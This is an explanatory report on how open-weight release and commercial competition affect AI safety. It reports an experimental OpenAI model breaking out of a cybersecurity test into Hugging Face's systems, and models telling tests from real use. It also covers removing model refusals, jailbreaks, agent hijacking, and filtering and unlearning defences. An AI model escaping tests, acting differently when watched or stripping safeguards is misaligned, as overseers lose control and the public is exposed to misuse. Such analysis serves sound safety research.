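# How Open Release and Commercial Competition Affect the Safety of Advanced AI

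## What do open release and commercial competition mean?

Open release means publishing the numbers that make up a trained AI model so that anyone can download and run a copy. A company can instead keep the model on its own computers and sell access to it. Commercial competition is the rivalry among AI developers for customers, investment and a technical lead. It affects when and how companies release their models. Both open release and competition affect safety because the most capable models can now find and exploit security flaws in software, and have other abilities that could do great damage if misused.

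Two questions run through the debate. One is whether publishing a model makes AI harder to control. The other is whether competition makes developers test less, release sooner and drop precautions because a competitor has dropped them or might (critics call this a race to the bottom). The two are connected. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, pointed out that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to publish. Where this is possible, one developer's caution improves safety less than it seems to. Much of the evidence on both questions comes from companies with money at stake. Sellers of closed models gain if governments restrict open ones, publishers of open models gain if governments don't, and chip makers can sell hardware to anyone who wants to run a downloaded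 model.

### Weights, and what it takes to run them

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on over 100 experts, explains that a weight is the strength of one connection between two units. Training sets the weights automatically. The model produces an output, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, and this repeats over enormous quantities of text, images or sound. At the end, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and a comparatively small program to apply them has a working copy of the model. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, whereas Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

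Running the copy requires specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), with enough fast memory to hold the weights. The memory must be fast because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the computer passes the text so far through the weights. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which for practical purposes means weights. At four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes. The design splits much of the network into 896 "experts" and uses only 16 of them for any one token, so each token uses about 104 billion weights. This reduces calculation but doesn't save much memory, because the next token may need different experts.

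The whole Kimi K3 model barely fits on one Nvidia DGX B300 server, which has eight GPUs, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from vLLM, a project that makes software for running large models. Running it on Nvidia's B200 chips instead takes at least 16 of them. Moonshot recommends 64 or more such chips for a service with many users, according to a post by the cloud company Northflank that also advertises its own hosting.

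So not everyone who can download a model can use it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the risk of misuse from the very largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Z.ai, a Chinese developer and one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes such models itself. The conclusion is fair but limited, because users can rent the machines instead of buying them, and some strong models are smaller than Kimi K3. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and its page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, links to 37 versions that use fewer bits per weight and so need less memory.

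### Closed, open-weight and open source

A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private, so people can use it only through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A model can be open-weight even if its training data and code aren't released, and most developers of open-weight models keep these private.

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves the term "open source" for models released with training data and code as well as weights, which let others replicate the model or study how it came about. His examples include OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the group EleutherAI. He classes the better-known models (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM) as open weights and puts Nvidia's Nemotron models somewhere in between, since Nvidia releases much of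 its data but not all. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Journalists and companies still call these models "open source".

The missing training data is a loss for science, because nobody outside the company can rebuild the model from scratch without it. It matters less for safety, because the weights alone are enough for fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital can fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and a speaker of a minority language can teach it that language. Someone else can use the same method to remove the model's safeguards, which are measures meant to stop it from causing or assisting harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous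 requests.

Licences are a weaker limit. Z.ai allows commercial use of GLM-5.3 and requires a security review only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report. Meta's licences for its Llama models go further and forbid some uses. But a developer enforces a licence through the courts, against people it can identify. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted a Llama model despite an explicit ban.

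### From internal use to public download

A developer can keep a model entirely in-house, let anyone download it, or choose one of several options in between. The table adapts a scale from Bengio and colleagues and adds a row for access by approval.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Everything | Google's Flamingo |
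| Approved users only | Use the model after registration or vetting | Choose the users, watch them, cut them off | OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models for cybersecurity |
| Hosted app | Use the model through one product | Filter requests, close accounts, change the model | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Connect their own software to the model | The same | Claude 4 |
| Fine-tuning through the API | Adapt the model without holding its weights | The same, and refuse a fine-tuning job | GPT-5 |
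| Public weights | Run, copy and modify the model anywhere | Enforce a licence, if there is one | Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Public weights, data and code | Also study and repeat the training | Enforce a licence, if there is one | BLOOM, OLMo |

A developer can move down this table gradually. In a staged release, it gives access to selected users, then to more, and publishes the weights last, if at all. This leaves time to find faults while the developer can still fix them. Restricted access may also be permanent, though at first it looks much like a staged release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of security exploits, with Z.ai, which held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of tests with vetted partners and then published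 them.

Open and closed models differ because a company cannot take back a model once it has published it. If the model is closed, the company can withdraw an app, suspend a customer or replace a faulty model on its servers overnight, and it can still open the model later. Hugging Face and similar sites can delete a published model's page, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but this doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* showed 410,074 downloads in a single month. One user or automated system may download the same file many times, but even a small fraction of that number would be too many copies to trace. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control how people use or modify the model after publication.

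Weights can also become public against the developer's will. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Someone with legitimate access can also leak the weights, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

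Misuse means using a model to cause harm intentionally, such as when a fraudster has it write convincing letters or an attacker has it write malicious code. This can happen even when the model works perfectly. The main defence is to keep dangerous help away from people who would abuse it, which is why arguments about open weights are mostly about misuse.

In an accident, a system fails to work as its developer or user intended, though nobody means any harm. For example, it may invent a fact or produce faulty code that someone then relies on. Tse and colleagues describe two kinds of accident to which open-weight models are especially prone. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's safeguards without the user noticing. A flaw in a popular open model also spreads to the products that other companies build on it, and the original developer cannot force those companies to fix it.

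Loss of control, the least familiar of the three, occurs when AI systems act against their operators' wishes in ways that people cannot stop or correct. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a type of malfunction, but it deserves separate treatment because an ordinary malfunction ends when someone switches the system off. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities. Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* recounts how, in the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Breaking out of a test is not loss of control in the strict sense, which requires that people have no clear way of getting control back, but it does make the possibility harder to dismiss.

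It is uncertain how much open release adds to this third danger. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave it off their list of risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Z.ai has an interest in keeping the list short. Still, the model that got into Hugging Face was not open, and a company can lose control of a system whose weights it has never published. But little evidence can be expected yet, because such events have hardly begun to happen, and if a system had to be shut down, thousands of independent copies would be harder to shut down than one.

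### Who competes, and what they sell

In late 2026, the best-known developers of closed models are the American companies OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). They sell app subscriptions and API access billed by usage. The newsletter Interconnects, in a review of 2025, counted only four substantive providers of closed models and far more providers of open ones.

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models: Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM). Among American companies, Meta, Nvidia and Amazon have all published weights. OpenAI's main products are closed, but it also published two open-weight models in 2025. Open and closed models are not far apart in ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier (the highest level that any closed model had reached)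 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, as of 3 December 2026.

Most companies that give away these expensive models have something else to sell, or sell the same model in a more convenient form. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 through its own API and promised to release the weights later in July, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, another DeepLearning.AI article. Few customers want to run a machine with eight of Nvidia's best chips, so many will pay Moonshot to do it. But they can also pay another provider, because anyone with a modern rack of AI chips may run the model and charge for it, with few restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3*. Nvidia is in a safer position, since it sells the chips whichever model succeeds.

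Competition therefore puts different pressure on the two groups. A closed developer can charge a high price for tasks that only its model can do, but Interconnects describes how costs fall steeply once an open model can do the same task. The closed developer then needs a better model to sell. An open developer needs to stay close behind the closed ones and stand out from a dozen other open developers trying to do the same. Delay costs both groups money, and safety testing takes time. Bengio and colleagues say that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed before risk management. Separate evidence is needed to show how often companies give in to that pressure.

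### A short timeline

- February to November 2019: OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first, because it feared misuse of the full model.
- March 2023: The weights of LLaMA, which Meta had offered to approved researchers only, leaked onto the public internet about a week after the announcement.
- January 2025: DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that performed comparably to OpenAI's closed o1 on a number of tests.
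- August 2025: OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after fine-tuning them for harmful tasks to see how dangerous they could become.
- 27 July 2026: Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, then the largest known open-weight model.
- 28 August 2026: Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, two weeks after announcing the model and warning of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws.

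## What control does a developer lose by publishing a model's weights?

A company that runs a model on its own servers trains it to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate programs, called filters or classifiers, to screen what users type and what the model writes back. The company also searches its records for signs of abuse, closes the accounts of people who break its rules, fixes faults as they turn up, and can switch the model off. Only the refusal training is in the weights. The other protections depend on the company's servers, so people who download the model don't get them.

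| Protection | While the developer hosts the model | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines many harmful requests, though clever wording can get round this | It comes with the download, but users can remove it |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs block suspicious requests and answers | Whoever runs the model decides whether to use any |
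| Monitoring | The developer can search its records for patterns of abuse | The developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines |
| Account bans | The developer can shut out a user it has caught | A user running a private copy has no account to close |
| Patches | One update reaches every user | A new version helps only those who install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can take the model offline or bring back an older version | The developer can close its own service and download page, but existing copies keep working |
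| Labels on AI-made content | The developer can add hidden marks to what the model produces | Users can leave the marks out or train them away |

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute describes the loss of monitoring, filters and bans as permanent, because all three require control over access to the model.

The last column of the table is a little too pessimistic about ordinary business use. A bank that runs an open model to answer customers has its own reasons to keep filters and records, and Z.ai can still apply safeguards to the version of GLM that it hosts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) considers filters well worth releasing alongside a model, even though anyone who holds the weights can easily disable them. Such filters can protect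 against accidents and misuse by the bank's customers, but not against misuse by whoever runs the model.

Monitoring is perhaps the biggest loss, because a single request often reveals little about the person making it. Someone looking for flaws in a program may be its maintainer or a thief, and a developer can sometimes tell which from the account's other activity. The developer has no such record for an open model. This lack of monitoring already matters for image generators. In the conference talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) cited the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that offenders prefer open models for making sexual abuse images of children because the models run offline on their own devices, where there is little chance of moderation or detection.

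A developer can still release patches for an open model, but they spread slowly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one open model for agent hijacking in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and a model working as someone's assistant carries them out. GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly available attack that CAISI tried. When an automated system searched for new attacks, the model resisted them longer than other open models did, but not as long as the American closed ones. If Z.ai fixes this weakness in a later model, products built on GLM-5.2 will stay exposed until their makers switch to the new one.

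The developer also loses the ability to withdraw the model. OpenAI could return to an earlier version of GPT-4o when an update went wrong, but it can't do this with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper, O'Brien and colleagues found had over 3 million downloads a month. Users may value this, and AISI counts it as a benefit that no provider can change or discontinue an open model that users depend on.

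### Why users can remove refusals so easily

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, from an enormous body of text. Later refusal training changes how the model responds to dangerous requests but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, and Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. A person who wants a compliant model may therefore only have to undo the refusal training, without adding any dangerous knowledge.

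A model's refusals are easy to remove. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reviews research that traced refusal to a narrow part of a model's internal activity, which people can change without doing much harm to its other abilities. Using 2024 technology, one team removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

Sokhansanj also tested 20 altered models with unsafe requests on matters such as election disinformation and help with crimes. Unaltered models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the altered ones with 80.0%. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. These figures measure only compliance, and a model that complies can still give useless answers. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured dangerous ability in biochemistry and hacking, and found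 that removing safeguards exposes more of it in larger models.

Ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, probably because the weights that produce them also produce its other behaviour, and fine-tuning adjusts those weights to fit the new examples. Suppose a hospital trains a model on thousands of medical notes. In every example the right response is to write the note, so the training doesn't reward the model for keeping its ability to refuse. The hospital then finds that the notes are good and has no particular reason to check whether the model would now help someone make a poison.

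Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Researchers working on tamper-resistant safeguards can therefore only hope to make them harder to remove.

### One skilled person, many users

Altering a model takes some skill, but only one person has to do it. Others can then copy the altered file, compress it to run on an ordinary computer, and add a chat window. The person who uses it may know nothing about how any of this works. Tse and colleagues acknowledge in Z.ai's own framework that a single modification can put a model with compromised safeguards into the hands of many users.

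*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the most detailed count of models with their safeguards deliberately removed. The company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 3,471 such models, plus 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 for each model. The people who make the copies are mostly not the people who altered the models. For example, others made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models. On GitHub, a site for sharing software, the company found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an altered model. Of these, 110 mention a link to a messaging app, where people can use the model by chatting with it.

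Even the first step now needs less skill. 10a Labs found that producers made about 89 altered models a month until late 2025, when a new program automated the work, and about 338 a month afterwards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, quotes the head of a security company as saying that a senior data scientist's job can now be done on a $400 laptop. The company sells safety testing to AI developers, so it has an interest in raising alarm, but the claim is consistent with the growth on Hugging Face, which listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method in May 2026, against about 600 in 2024.

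Nobody knows the total. Casper estimated about 7,000 in late 2025, Sokhansanj drew on 8,608 model pages, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, gathered 17,104 candidates. Each count depends on the search words used, some of which also match models that don't belong in the count. 10a Labs used an AI classifier to check its 17,727 search results and discarded nearly a third. Many of the remaining pages hold copies of the same few models.

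A large number of altered models also doesn't necessarily mean a large amount of harm. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which makes them small enough for laptops and far from the frontier. The company classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, because they could serve good or bad purposes. As examples of good uses, Michigan Public mentions security researchers, who use models without refusals, and police, who may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. The developer of one program that removes refusals argues that without such tools, a handful of companies decide what is acceptable for everyone.

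10a Labs doubts that hosting sites could get rid of the altered models by deleting them, because copies survive under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites. But in its own data, three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and Sokhansanj likewise found that the top 5% of providers had over 60% of downloads. Deleting a few busy accounts would therefore probably inconvenience many casual users, though not anyone who had already saved a copy.

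### How often does GLM-5.2 refuse?

Some open models refuse so little that users hardly need to alter them. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model refused none of them. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

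GLM-5.2 does refuse some requests, which qualifies that result. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and gave the model 30 hacking requests, each with a plainly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI reworded them with the best of 30 publicly known tricks. It refused none of ten other tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws but stated no bad intent. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

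So GLM-5.2 responds to how a request sounds, and a hacker can easily avoid mentioning criminal intent. AISI similarly found that the safeguards on recent open models barely interfered with its hacking tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times. Simple techniques got past the safeguards of the later GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Z.ai's competitor Anthropic.

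Openness doesn't explain all of these results. Z.ai chose how strictly to train GLM-5.2, and could have published a stricter model. Stricter isn't always better, because a model that refuses every hacking task also refuses people who are trying to fix security flaws. Openness does make the developer's choice matter less. A stricter GLM-5.2 would have done better in both sets of tests, but someone could still have removed its refusals afterwards. CAISI tested only versions with their refusal training intact, and calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

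### Closed models also fail

Defenders of open models can fairly reply that closed models are not secure. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, such as posing the request as a poem. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many kinds of request) in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Michigan Public notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence despite their guardrails.

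Customers can tamper with some closed models in some of the ways anyone can tamper with a downloaded one, because several developers let them fine-tune a model through a paid service without seeing its weights. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the studies showing how fine-tuning can undo safeguards used these services.

After release, the developer of a closed model can still patch a jailbreak, reject a suspicious fine-tuning job and ban the customer who sent it. It may not do so promptly, and someone who wants a single dangerous answer may need only one jailbreak that works for one afternoon. Hosting offers more protection against long projects. A criminal who uses a hosted model to break into company networks week after week has to send it thousands of requests, and each one gives the developer another chance to notice. If the criminal runs a private copy instead, the developer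 can't see the requests or patch the model. Closed models are safer in this respect, but how much safer depends on how well the developer monitors its users.

### Does publication make loss of control more likely?

The risks above involve a person using the model to do harm. Loss of control is the risk that the model itself starts to act against its operators' wishes. This could happen if training left it with an alignment flaw, meaning a lasting tendency to pursue something its developer did not intend. The flaw might go undetected for a long time if it appears only in situations that the developer's tests don't reproduce.

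The case against publishing a model's weights is that the developer can't withdraw the model if it turns out to be flawed. Suppose a flaw is discovered six months after release, when many people are using the model to operate their computers. If the developer hosts the model, it can stop every copy within hours. If it has published the weights, the model is running on thousands of machines, inside products whose users may not know which model they contain, and the developer can only ask people to stop. Anthropic made a short version of this argument in a July 2026 statement. It listed serious alignment problems among the dangers of powerful AI, and said that open models potentially carry a higher risk because they are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw. Anthropic sells closed models, though in the same statement it opposed a ban on open ones.

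The argument depends on dangerous flaws getting through testing, and there is reason to think some will. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass them, and its developer would publish it in good faith.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. It assumes that the developer of a closed model can always switch it off, but the developer must notice the problem, be willing to lose the revenue, and still have the system on its own servers. A system that had copied itself elsewhere would be as hard to recall as a published one. Closed models are also ahead in ability, so the skills needed to escape control will probably appear in them first, as the intrusion at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model suggests.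 That could give publishers of open models a little warning, but flaws come from how a particular model was trained, so good behaviour in one company's model is weak evidence about another's. The largest open models run mostly in data centres, so cloud companies could shut down many copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 if they knew which customers were running it, but they could not shut down a small model on a laptop.

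Publication might also create flaws that the original model didn't have. If harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, it might also weaken other trained behaviour, such as stopping when told to stop. Somebody could also remove that behaviour on purpose, or train a model to pursue a goal without any human supervision. This is plausible, but the tests described above don't settle it. Sokhansanj, SaferAI and CAISI examined only whether models would carry out harmful requests, not whether an altered model still lets people correct it or shut it down.

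On the other side, Tse and colleagues, from Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, left loss of control off their list of risks for lack of substantial evidence. They don't say that loss of control is unlikely. They keep the limits on it that a companion framework sets for all advanced models, and they promise to add it to the list if evidence appears. They seem right about the evidence, since nobody has shown that publishing a model's weights led to a loss of control or made one more likely.

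Missing evidence counts against a risk only if evidence would probably have turned up had the risk been real. If we would be nearly as likely to see no cases if open release makes loss of control worse as if it doesn't, then seeing none should hardly change anyone's mind.

We would probably have seen few cases of loss of control involving open models whether or not open release raises the risk. Loss of control is still a new possibility, and cases involving open models would be hard to find because no one collects records of what all the private copies do. Tse and colleagues say that decentralised release makes the use and effects of these models harder to track, and so makes it harder to identify all of their risks. Their list of accidents includes a related problem, that a popular open model's ability to game monitoring after release could spread to other products.

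The same reasoning does not support the claim that the added danger is large. It is well established that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer stop a flawed model everywhere at once. This would make a failure of that model harder to end, but nobody has measured whether publication would also make such failures more likely.

A developer can reasonably wait for evidence when it can reverse its decision, as it can with a hosted model. With a published model, the evidence might come from copies the developer can no longer reach. For dangerous abilities in general, Tse and colleagues want open developers to set stricter limits before release because so few controls remain afterwards. It's hard to see why loss of control should be an exception. Anthropic would use testing before release to determine whether open models pose an increased risk. That is better than waiting for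 an accident, but testing is least reliable for a model that behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

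## Can safeguards be built into the weights?

Refusal training is easy to undo because it leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. A developer can try to do better by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, or by training a finished model to forget it and resist relearning it. Both methods are meant to provide tamper resistance, which means making a safeguard so hard to undo that fewer people manage it.

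### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in what text the team had removed from the training data. To test for this ignorance safely, the team used public questions on related but fairly harmless knowledge, such as which viruses can carry genes into cells that aren't dividing.

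The filter had two steps, because running an AI model over hundreds of millions of documents would take a lot of computation. First, a simple program searched each document for words on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. Over 90% of documents contained so few of these words that they were kept without further checks. A small classifier then checked whether each remaining document was about the unwanted topics or just ordinary biology. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

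For most of the training text, the team used the blocklist alone and threw out everything it caught, about 8% of documents. The classifier made the final decision only for some models, and only on the higher-quality text used near the end of training. The filtering was deliberately crude because the team preferred losing harmless documents to missing harmful ones. Even so, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On the harder version of the biology test, which doesn't show the model a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance.

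The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the unwanted documents. The attack used 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. It ran for about 10,000 steps, each of which adjusted the weights once after a batch of 16 examples. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose only protection came from later training.

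O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand, and Casper and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, think this might cost only tens of dollars. Finding suitable text may be a bigger obstacle. The biology questions and documents cost their makers over $200,000, and a dangerous collection would probably require rarer expertise. It's still unclear how good the text must be for an attack to work, so it's hard to say how much protection this obstacle gives.

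### Where filtering failed

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked each one with and without the paper's summary, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the summary. This matters because many AI products can now search the web and add what they find to the prompt.

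This failure is less serious when the answer is a single fact, since anyone who can search for the page can also read it. It is more serious when the task requires finding and combining many papers. On such a task, a model that had studied the subject might be much more useful than an ignorant one with a search tool, just as human experts search better than beginners. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

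Filtering also did little for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, according to an OpenAI study that Casper and colleagues cite. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used to remove it. Without those details, it is unclear why filtering helped gpt-oss so little. The filter may have been too narrow, or the models may have pieced together the missing information from harmless text, a possibility that Casper and colleagues list among the open problems.

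### Training a model to forget

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model. One of the better-tested methods is circuit breaking. The developer records the internal activity that harmful and harmless text produce in the model, then adjusts the weights until the harmful text produces activity unrelated to the original while the harmless text produces the same activity as before. If this works, the model can no longer process the harmful subject coherently.

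Tamper-resistant training adds a simulated attacker. During training, the developer repeatedly tries to restore the unwanted ability, either by fine-tuning the model or by disturbing its internal activity, and adjusts the weights to make these attempts less effective. The developer hopes that real attackers will then have the same difficulty.

To test resistance, researchers fine-tune the protected model on harmful examples and see how much training it takes for the ability to return. They may measure this in steps, examples, tokens or money, which makes claims hard to compare. For example, at 16 examples per step, a defence that withstands 300 steps has withstood 4,800 examples.

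Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attacked such defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. One reason is that a fine-tuning attack has many settings, including the size of each adjustment and the choice of examples. Designers usually train a defence against a narrow range of attacks, so it can fail against other settings, and an attacker can keep trying until one works.

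A deeper problem is that these methods seem to hide knowledge without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology. The models protected by circuit breaking quickly recovered the unwanted knowledge, which they could hardly have done if it had been gone. The filtered models still lacked that knowledge after the fine-tuning.

Casper and colleagues report that when an unlearning defence survives repeated fine-tuning, the model usually loses much of its general knowledge and fluency. A developer competing on quality will be reluctant to accept that loss.

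Combining filtering with circuit breaking helps somewhat. Circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using dangerous information in the prompt, which filtering alone could not do. But fine-tuning the model and then putting the dangerous information in the prompt defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried. They also added false biology to the training text, hoping this would make a model harder to retrain than one that simply lacked the knowledge. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the models' scores.

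### Does resistance grow with the size of the model?

Some 2026 experiments suggest that it might be possible to build safeguards into the weights. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made models unlearn medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, during the first stage of training. They removed the fifth of the training text most related to medicine. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that changed the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

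The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model had to be fine-tuned on before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on everything.

| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering, with unlearning during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
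| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, the attack took about 20 times as long with unlearning during training as with filtering alone, compared with three times as long in the smallest. Unlearning after training added little time at any model size.

The absolute numbers are much less impressive. Two million tokens is about fifteen books' worth of text, and an attacker could easily collect that much medical writing. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and tested the models on medical questions, their method also stopped outperforming a finer filter that removes individual medical words and phrases.

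Filtering alone failed after 0.1 million tokens here, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million, but the two studies used different tests. The test here measured how well a model predicts medical papers, and a model can probably improve at that just by picking up their vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions, which requires knowing the facts. A figure for tamper resistance is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which test produced it.

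*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines filtering in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to study and design proteins. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at handling viral proteins but not others, and here too the effect tended to be stronger in larger models.

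These results are encouraging because larger models could have proved better at filling the gaps that a filter leaves. But the largest protein model had 3 billion parameters, and the trend may not continue up to the size of Kimi K3, which has more than 900 times as many.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from part of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of that size, before publishing its weights in November 2026. According to the Reuters report *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing the weights of a model better at hacking than any existing one.

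*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a newsletter article based on Moonshot's announcement, reports that the company noticed its model getting steadily better at hacking during training, though nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. The company removed the security material and security tasks but kept the general coding tasks.

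Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on the removed material. Each model had to attack real programs with recently disclosed flaws, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. It received the program, its source code and a short hint, and succeeded if it could make the program run code of the model's choosing within three attempts. The version trained on the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81% and the older Kimi K3 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot designed and ran the test itself, and it has an interest in appearing both capable and careful.

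The removal made the released model fail twice as often as the other version, but this erased only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The most likely explanation is that most of the skills a hacker needs are also skills a programmer needs. To exploit a flaw or fix a bug, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does, notice a mistake and test ideas until one works. Moonshot could not have removed those skills without ruining the model for the programmers it hopes to attract.

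The timing of the removal may also have mattered. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training. A developer that did the same with hacking material might see a larger drop, but would have to train a very expensive model from scratch to find out. Moonshot's comparison also doesn't measure tamper resistance, because it doesn't show how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points.

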